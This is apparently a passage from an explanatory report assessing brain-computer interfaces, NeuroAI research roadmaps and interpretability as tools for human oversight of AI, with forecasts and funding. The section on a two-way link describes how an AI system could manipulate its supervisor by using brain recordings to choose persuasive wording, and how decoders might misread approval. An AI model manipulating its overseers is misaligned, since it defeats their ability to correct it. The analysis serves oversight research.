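| Instant answers through a perfect implant | 24,000 |
| Summaries half as long | 12,500 |
| People review only 1% of the agents | 245 |

The reading time is invented, and some actions would take much longer than 48 seconds to judge. A longer reading time makes the implant look worse. The implant would look better only if supervisors could judge an action at a glance, for instance by seeing that a robot arm was about to hit someone.

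Most of the 500 bits per second are also unnecessary. If supervisors approve 999 actions in 1,000, they could stay silent about those and send only the identity of each agent they want to stop. They would stop 30 agents per minute, and identifying one agent out of 30,000 takes about 15 bits, so they would need to send only 7.4 bits per second. One person with a keyboard could nearly manage that. The hard part is discovering which 30 agents to stop, and an implant that records from the motor cortex doesn't help with that.

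Shorter summaries and automatic selection also carry risks, because supervisors then depend on the software that summarizes or selects. If it omits a dangerous action, supervisors will not see that action, even with an implant. This is a reason to work on the monitors and audits covered earlier, which determine what supervisors see.

Burns also hopes for faster intervention. In the system used by the man with ALS, words appear on the screen 160 to 240 milliseconds after the brain activity, and the software then takes a median of 1.8 seconds to finalise the sentence. Card and colleagues found that sentences of 20 words or more took about five seconds. A decoder built only to recognise "stop" could be much quicker, since it wouldn't have to wait for a sentence to end. But compared with pressing a button, it would save a healthy person at most the small fraction of a second a signal takes to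 travel down the arm and move a finger. Where that fraction matters, an automatic cut-off would be faster than any person.

### A link that runs both ways

A common objection to connecting people to AI is that an advanced system with access to a supervisor's brain might manipulate the person who is supposed to restrain it. Altman has suggested one answer. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* quotes him as saying he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and that perhaps he wants the interface to be "read-only".

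A read-only implant removes the most alarming risk, that an AI system could stimulate the supervisor's brain. But the system can still influence the supervisor through the replies it shows on a screen. If it also received the brain recordings, it could learn which explanations made the supervisor relax and which raised doubts, and choose its words accordingly. Keeping the recordings from the system and giving it only the supervisor's final verdict would prevent this. Any company that wanted a smooth, conversational product would have a reason to share the recordings with the system instead.

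The decoder is another weak point. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that fast interfaces will benefit from AI that can interpret a person's intent and work reliably with limited and noisy signals. A good guess is better than silence for someone who can't speak, but when a person is supervising an AI system, it means that another AI system partly decides what they said. The speech implant already uses a large language model to choose between possible sentences. If the software drops "not" from "I do not approve", it reverses the verdict, and a model that favours likely sentences may well do this when approval is the usual answer.

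Supervisors could protect themselves by confirming important verdicts in another way. The man with ALS can correct his sentences by looking at buttons on the screen, and a supervisor could confirm a verdict like that or by pressing a key. But each confirmation would use up some of the time the implant was meant to save.

Kunz and colleagues found that words people silently read or hear produce patterns in the speech area similar to those for words they try to say. If an AI system put the word "approve" on the screen, a poorly trained decoder might therefore detect approval when the supervisor was only reading. Nobody seems to have tested this in a supervision task, and it would be worth trying with existing participants before anyone relied on such a decoder.

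### Mental privacy

The same similarity between spoken and unspoken words worries people about privacy. Kunz and colleagues trained decoders only on attempted speech and found that the decoders could also decode inner speech at better than chance. The researchers also found that they could tell the two apart, because activity in the motor cortex differs along a particular direction, which they call the motor-intent dimension, depending on whether the person intends to move. This dimension was present even in a man who can move only his eyes.

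The researchers used this difference to build a safeguard. They trained a decoder on recordings of both attempted and imagined sentences, with the imagined ones labelled as silence. The decoder learned to ignore inner speech and decoded attempted speech no less accurately, although they tested it only on stored recordings. For interfaces meant to decode inner speech, they tried a lock that required one participant to imagine a keyword before the system would decode anything. The system correctly detected whether she had done so in 98.75% of trials.

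These safeguards stop a device from outputting private words, but they do not protect against someone who has the recordings and trains a different decoder on them, perhaps years later with better methods. In the study by Card and colleagues, the system saved data from every session to train future decoders, unless the man switched on a privacy mode. He volunteered for a medical trial and gains a great deal from it. An employee required to have an implant to supervise AI would be in a weaker position, since the employer might want to know whether the employee was bored, distracted or privately opposed to a decision.

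A device could reduce the danger by decoding signals on the spot and deleting the recordings immediately, but at least with present methods, developers need those recordings to keep the decoder accurate. The man's decoder adjusts continuously as his brain signals drift, and engineers trained it on everything he had previously said outside privacy mode and marked as correct.

### Surgery and the pace of trials

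Brain surgery carries risks that a paralysed person may reasonably accept but a healthy office worker probably would not. Altman said he "would definitely not sew something to my brain". Neuralink also has few participants. If it kept adding them at the rate between January and May 2026, about five in four months, it would reach 50 around the end of 2027, and all of them would be patients with their own reasons for taking part. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* gives October 2028 as the completion date of Neuralink's speech trial, which is an early feasibility study. A company would then need larger trials before it could offer the device widely, and separate evidence to justify implanting healthy people.

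It is less clear how long an implant would last. The man with ALS still had usable signals on more than 90% of his electrodes after 19 months. Impact Lab's *Breakthrough in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) describes a Dutch woman with ALS who used a simpler implant at home from 2015 until 2023 and stopped after its performance declined. Her doctors found no fault in the device and suspected that the disease had damaged the brain tissue it relied on. A healthy supervisor wouldn't face that problem, but might need the implant to work for decades.

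Merge Labs hopes to avoid deep surgery. Its founders want to use ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain and, according to Norman, resolve details of about a tenth of a millimetre. Merge would add proteins to the neurons, presumably through gene therapy, so that ultrasound could detect their activity directly instead of through blood volume. Core Memory points out that no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first devices might still have to sit inside the skull, on the membrane around the brain. Blania expects the work to take many years and says a lot of scientific risk remains.

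This timetable fits badly with a plan to supervise advanced AI within five years. Developers who need better oversight in that time can improve what supervisors see and reduce how much they have to read, neither of which requires surgery. Implants already have one clear use in supervision, which is to let more people take part. Someone who can hold a full-time job through a speech implant could also review the work of AI agents, which is mostly reading for any reviewer.

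## The research programmes and their schedules

A research programme meant to make advanced AI systems safer has to produce something useful before those systems arrive. The main plan for neurotechnology came from a philanthropic foundation in 2024 and covers about seven years. A company that builds AI models set the best-known target in explainable AI, which is for 2027.

### The 2024 roadmap for neuroscience

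The Amaranth Foundation, which funds research on longevity and neuroscience, released *NeuroAI for AI Safety* in late 2024. Mineault and colleagues work at the foundation and at ten other organisations, including Stanford, MIT and the Allen Institute. They wrote the roadmap for neuroscientists who want to contribute to AI safety and for funders deciding what to support. Many of its ideas had previously appeared only in blog posts, white papers and short talks.

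The roadmap sorts proposals by the safety problem they address, using a scheme that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2018. Robustness means coping safely with unexpected inputs, specification means getting a system to do what people intend, and assurance means checking that it works as intended. The label "simulation" is for proposals that try to reproduce a human mind with all its safety-relevant properties, which would be relevant to all three problems.

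| Proposal | Safety problem | Feasibility, according to Mineault and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Build "digital twins" of the senses and copy their robustness | Robustness | Twins likely feasible now in mice and monkeys, speculative in people |
| Simulate brain activity and behaviour in a virtual body | Simulation | Considerable progress likely within a few years, but value for safety hard to judge |
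| Simulate a brain in biophysical detail from its wiring | Simulation | Less appealing in the short term, mainly for lack of data |
| Build formal models of how people think and decide | Simulation, assurance | Within reach of current technology, but expensive |
| Train AI on brain data | Specification, robustness | Promising, but needs long recordings and a task where behaviour tells too little |
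| Train AI in stages that mirror evolution | Specification | Ambitious, with a separate test for each stage |
| Infer the goals that the brain pursues | Specification | Promising but hard, because current methods can't tell rival answers apart |
| Use neuroscience methods to interpret AI | Assurance | Already under way |

Mineault and colleagues do not rank the eight by feasibility, but their evidence is much stronger for some than for others. They give the most detailed estimate for digital twins of vision. Pooling ten studies, they found that a twin's accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

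share of response explained = σ(a log t + c)

Here t is the recording time, a and c are constants fitted to the data, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Predicting 80% of the explainable response would take about 3 hours of recording in a monkey's primary visual cortex, 8 hours in a mouse's, and 26 hours in a monkey's V4, a later visual area. A session with current probes lasts 3 to 4 hours. If researchers pooled data from many animals, they might need only 2 or 3 hours of recording from each new one.

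It is less clear that a digital twin would make AI much safer. Mineault and colleagues simulated the idea, using an artificial network that was already hard to fool as a stand-in for the brain. A second network learned to copy its answers, and in some runs its internal activity too. With the smallest training set, the second network got 45% of maliciously altered inputs right when it copied only the answers, and 62% when it also copied the activity. Training directly on altered inputs, the standard defence, gave 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point, a gain they compare to doubling the computing power used for the standard defence. But the simulation gave the second network almost perfect "recordings", and in a further test, increasing noise reduced the benefit and eventually removed it.

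Simulating a whole human brain from its wiring is at the other extreme. Mapping the wiring with electron microscopes would cost an estimated $20 trillion to $59 trillion, mostly because people have to check the software's tracing of each neuron. Newer methods label every neuron with its own molecular barcode, which an ordinary light microscope can read. If barcodes made human checking unnecessary, Mineault and colleagues think a human map could cost less than $1 billion and take less than ten years. They also suggest that the cost could fall below $1 million per cubic centimetre, but a human brain is about 1,300 cubic centimetres, so a map for under $1 billion would require a cost below about $770,000 per cubic centimetre. The map would show which neurons connect but not reliably how strongly, and it would leave out how the connections change as a person learns.

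### What the roadmap asks for

Mineault and colleagues recommend five projects for a coordinated effort within seven years, which means by about the end of 2031:

- Better recording devices for animals and people, including long-lasting electrodes and functional ultrasound.
- Large recordings of brains during rich, natural behaviour.
- Virtual animals with realistic bodies, good enough that an observer could not distinguish their behaviour from that of real ones.
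- A reconstruction of the circuits behind robust behaviour, including a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with simplified neurons.
- General-purpose models trained on brain data from many species.

They think these would suit a national laboratory, a dedicated non-profit or an ambitious start-up. They leave the rest to ordinary academic research, including better interpretability tools, benchmarks for human-like representations, and the use of neural data to make networks more robust. The recommendations include a schedule but no budget, so a funder can't tell which project would improve safety most per dollar.

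By late 2026 researchers had made progress on parts of this list, though not necessarily because of the roadmap. Simulation of the mouse cortex has advanced the most. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. Computers are evidently fast enough, but nobody yet has the measurements of neurons and connections needed to make the simulation behave like a living cortex. Brain-tuning has improved models' predictions of brain activity but has not yet produced gains in honesty or moral judgement. The neuroscience that has influenced AI developers most, such as the sparse coding behind sparse autoencoders, is much older than the roadmap.

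The proposal to model human thought relies on tasks that people do much better than AI, because those tasks should reveal what machines lack. In 2024 Mineault and colleagues gave ARC, a set of visual puzzles, as an example. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports that by July 2026 the model of that name had scored 97.5% on the first version of the benchmark. Harder versions still separate people from most models, but if a research team needs several years to collect human data, the gap it set out to study may close before it finishes.

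### Large recordings and brain maps

Most of the data these proposals need comes from projects with other purposes. When Mineault and colleagues counted in 2024, public archives held around 100,000 hours of neural recordings. The largest share of those hours came from electrodes inside the skulls of people with epilepsy, whom doctors monitor continuously for about a week. Recordings of single neurons came mostly from zebrafish and mice, and the ten largest datasets supplied more than 94% of them. A Canadian project, Courtois NeuroMod, scanned a few people for a very long time rather than surveying many, including while they watched about 50 hours of the television series *Friends*.

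Researchers have also mapped the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain and of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. The fly map took about 33 person-years of checking. Both maps are achievements for neuroscience and could be used in AI safety work, but no one has yet shown that an AI system built with them is safer than one built without them.

### A workshop, a consultancy and a grant-maker

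In January 2023, before the roadmap, 16 researchers met for two hours to consider how neurotechnology might help align AI with human values. They ranked six groups of ideas, including whole-brain emulation and interfaces that give an AI system a reward signal, by cost, feasibility, development time and likely impact. They expected the ideas with the most impact to take the longest and be the least feasible. The exception was using AI and other technology to extend a person's abilities, which they expected to be slow and difficult without a correspondingly large impact. Nobody chose to join the group ranking costs, so the organisers ranked them. The workshop produced only a rough ranking of ideas, which a laboratory could not use. One of the organisers, Sumner Norman, later co-founded Merge Labs.

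From 2016, AE Studio, a software consultancy, put its profits into brain-computer interfaces, hoping to make people capable enough to solve problems such as AI alignment. In late 2023, when it had about 150 staff, it announced that it was turning to alignment directly because it now expected advanced AI sooner. This change of plan is stronger evidence that the original route was too slow than an outsider's doubts would be, because the company had expertise in interfaces and a reason to keep believing in them.

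AE Studio's list of ten neglected ideas still includes work on neuroscience, such as finding out how the brain produces empathy and altruism, using brain-computer interfaces to map what people value, and training AI on neural feedback. The company says neural feedback would be practical only if the better reward signal outweighed the cost of collecting it. Another idea reverses the usual order by using advanced AI to speed up the development of interfaces, which would then make alignment researchers more capable. The difficulty is that an AI advanced enough to help would already need to be safe. The company has since published experiments on self-other overlap, a training method inspired by research on empathy. The method needs no brain recordings, which probably explains why it was ready sooner.

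The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, started a grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety, which AE Studio took as encouragement for its own strategy. The institute also hosted Burns's talk on interfaces for human oversight. Small grants can support early work that helps a larger funder decide what to fund, but they are unlikely to pay for new implants and the trials they require.

### Who funds explainable AI, and what they promise

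DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran an explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions, and that explanations helped most when the system was wrong. But they also reported that explanations could make people perform worse by giving them too much to interpret, and concluded that no single method suited every user and task. The programme also produced a public collection of software. Its experiments predate today's large language models and mostly tested how well people worked with a system that wasn't trying to mislead them, so they are more relevant to a doctor using a diagnostic program than to an auditor looking for a hidden aim.

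Anthropic has the clearest deadline. In his April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability", Amodei set the goal that interpretability should be able to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The company's audits have since made some use of internal methods, but whether it meets the target could depend on what counts as "most" and "reliably". In the benchmark of 56 altered models, the best tool, which did not rely on internal methods, succeeded in only 58% of runs. With little more than a year left, the target looks ambitious for obvious faults and out of reach for carefully hidden ones.

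Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from this kind of goal. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes a shift from reverse-engineering whole models to solving particular problems that bear on whether advanced AI goes well. The team picks a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real problem, and judges a method by whether it improves results on that task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, reading its chain of thought or training a probe, and designing something new only when those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity for a limited time, then use a proxy task to check that they have found something useful.

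The change partly reflects disappointment. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, describes a field that grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. In his summary, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". The pragmatic approach has already produced probes that detect misuse of Gemini. It has no finishing date and doesn't need one, because each project can be useful separately. Its main risk is that researchers can only build a proxy for a problem they have already thought of, whereas the goal of understanding whole models was partly to find problems they hadn't.

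OpenAI has taken a third approach with its sparse models, which its researchers hope to make as capable as GPT-3 at most. The company has a much more specific date for automating research. If both plans succeed, it will have an AI system that does research long before it has a similarly capable one that people can interpret.

Goodfire sells interpretability. In April 2025 it raised $50 million from investors that included Anthropic. Nine months later, Merge Labs announced about five times as much for brain interfaces. So far Goodfire has offered replications of published methods and Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable. It has a commercial reason to find models explainable, which makes tests by outsiders more important.

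Universities and non-profits supply many of those outsiders. Sharkey and colleagues brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Harvard, MIT and other organisations to list the field's open problems. But academics who study the most capable commercial models depend on what the developers choose to share. In 2026 the computer scientists Eric Horvitz and Robert West warned that understanding of AI is falling behind. The dates above support their warning, since the firmest schedules are for making models more capable.

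### How fast brains become readable

Recording technology improves exponentially, but more slowly than computing. To measure the trend, Mineault and colleagues used a language model to screen 44,000 neuroscience abstracts, checked the results by hand and added them to two earlier databases. From 151 papers, they estimated that the number of neurons in a single recording doubles every 5.2 ± 0.2 years for electrodes and every 1.6 years for imaging of glowing neurons. They cite an estimate that the computing power used in AI doubles every 6 to 10 months.

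If a quantity doubles every d years, then over five years it grows by a factor of

2^(5/d)

| What grows | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | 5.2 years | 1.9 times |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, if funders achieve the roadmap's target | 2 years | 5.7 times |
| Neurons recorded by imaging | 1.6 years | 8.7 times |
| AI compute, slower estimate | 10 months | 64 times |
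| AI compute, faster estimate | 6 months | 1,024 times |

Over five years, AI compute would grow 33 to 526 times as much as the number of neurons recorded with electrodes. Mineault and colleagues believe that enough money and a concerted effort could cut the doubling time for electrode recordings to two years. The number of recorded neurons would then grow nearly three times as much over the period, but still far less than AI compute.

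On current trends, electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons should be commonplace in 2035. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the number recorded would then have to double another 23 times to cover them all, which would take about 120 years at the current rate. Even if the number doubled every two years, it would take 46 years. Imaging is improving much faster, but it needs genetically altered neurons and a clear view of them, so researchers use it mainly in animals.

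These rates don't measure safety, however. AI systems don't become more capable in proportion to their compute, and digital twins don't improve in proportion to the number of neurons recorded. Mineault and colleagues expect accuracy to rise by roughly equal steps each time the data grows by the same factor. The slow growth in electrode numbers matters only if it keeps researchers from collecting enough data for a particular purpose. A twin of a mouse's visual cortex needs hours of recording, which is possible now. A simulation of a person's values might need recordings from a large part of the brain, in which case the slow growth would be a serious obstacle.

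AI compute can also help neuroscience. Better software can trace neurons in microscope images, clean up noisy signals and combine recordings from different animals. It can't make an animal learn a task in a minute, or shorten the years a trial must follow patients to see whether an implant lasts.

### How much time the forecasts leave

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. In July, the forecast from about 1,900 people on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 among its experts, assuming that general AI arrives before 2100. It uses a stricter definition of general AI, which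 requires a system to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Counting from October 2026, neural recording would grow by these factors before each date:

| Forecast | Electrodes, current trend | Electrodes, two-year doubling | Imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| October 2032 | 2.2 | 8 | 13 |
| 2050 | 21 | 2,900 | 21,000 |

If OpenAI meets its target, neurotechnology will have to rely on roughly the devices and data that exist today. That leaves brain-tuning on existing recordings, digital twins of animal vision, and neuroscience methods applied to AI. A new implant or a map of a human brain would arrive too late. The Metaculus date is about a year after the roadmap's projects are due to finish, which leaves little time to turn their results into safer AI systems. By 2050, almost everything in the roadmap could have been properly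 tested. The growth factors for 2050 are only illustrative, since trends rarely continue unchanged for over twenty years, and the imaging trend would reach every neuron in a mouse brain long before then.

The slow forecasts deserve less weight than their experts' standing suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But OpenAI's date is a target for its own product, and a system that automates AI research may not be generally capable. A funder who takes the whole range seriously would start with projects that can help within two years, and also fund longer ones in case AI arrives late. The longer projects would be easier to justify if they had medical benefits, because those benefits wouldn't depend on any forecast.

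Explainable AI researchers don't have to wait for better instruments, and more computing power lets them train larger dictionaries and run more auditing agents. But each new model can undo part of their work, and a researcher who takes a year to understand a model may finish after its developer has replaced it. Whether researchers can keep up depends on how much of the work AI systems can do and whether anyone can check the results. Methods that transfer from one model to the next, such as a procedure for training probes, are therefore more useful than a detailed map of one model.

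### When better brain data could make things worse

Bain and McCay worry that better brain data could make powerful AI cheaper to build and harder to regulate, so the slow progress of neurotechnology may not be only a disadvantage. This possibility is called neural democratisation because many more people would be able to build such systems.

At present, few organisations can afford the chips needed to train a leading model, and governments can identify them. Some laws rely on this. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. People learn from far less data than language models do, so brains may use methods of learning that AI developers haven't discovered. If brain recordings revealed a method that cut the computing needed by a factor of 100, a model that would have needed 5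 × 10²⁶ operations would need only 5 × 10²⁴. That is below the Act's threshold, and a much smaller group could train the model without attracting notice.

The roadmap gives some support to this worry. Mineault and colleagues prefer approaches that don't drastically increase capability, but their section on an evolutionary curriculum, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, lists more efficient use of data and lower computing costs among the expected benefits. A system that learns from as little data as an animal does may appeal to safety researchers, but it would also appeal to anyone who wants to build one without oversight.

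This has not happened yet. Training on brain recordings has produced only small gains, and ordinary software improvements already make AI cheaper without neuroscience. The worry therefore applies mainly if neurotechnology succeeds. This is awkward for its supporters, because brain data would help safety most if it contained something important that current training lacks, and it would then probably help capability too.

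One response is differential neurotechnology development, which means developing the technologies that mainly help safety before those that mainly make AI more powerful. Good candidates to go first are tools for interpreting networks and measurements of how brains respond to malicious inputs, which the roadmap identifies as a bottleneck. Research into how brains learn so much from so little data could wait until regulators can supervise AI without relying on counting chips. Interfaces that restore speech or movement have a strong claim to priority whatever happens in AI, much stronger than that of interfaces that give an AI system detailed information about its user's reactions. AE Studio accepts that interfaces could make malicious people more capable or help an AI system manipulate its users, and says that a research direction is not viable if nobody can find a way to avoid such dangers.

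Developing the technologies in a chosen order will be difficult, because the same electrode can record how a monkey resists a visual illusion and how it learns a new task in a few trials. Funders therefore have more influence over which experiments scientists run, and who can use the data, than over the devices themselves. But restricting the data could exclude AI safety researchers who have no access to a scanner. Mineault and colleagues want shared datasets and models that any laboratory can build on, partly so that these researchers can contribute. A sensible compromise would be to share recordings by default and to review, before release, the few that could reveal a much more efficient way to learn. However, there is no established test for recognising such a recording before anyone has used it.
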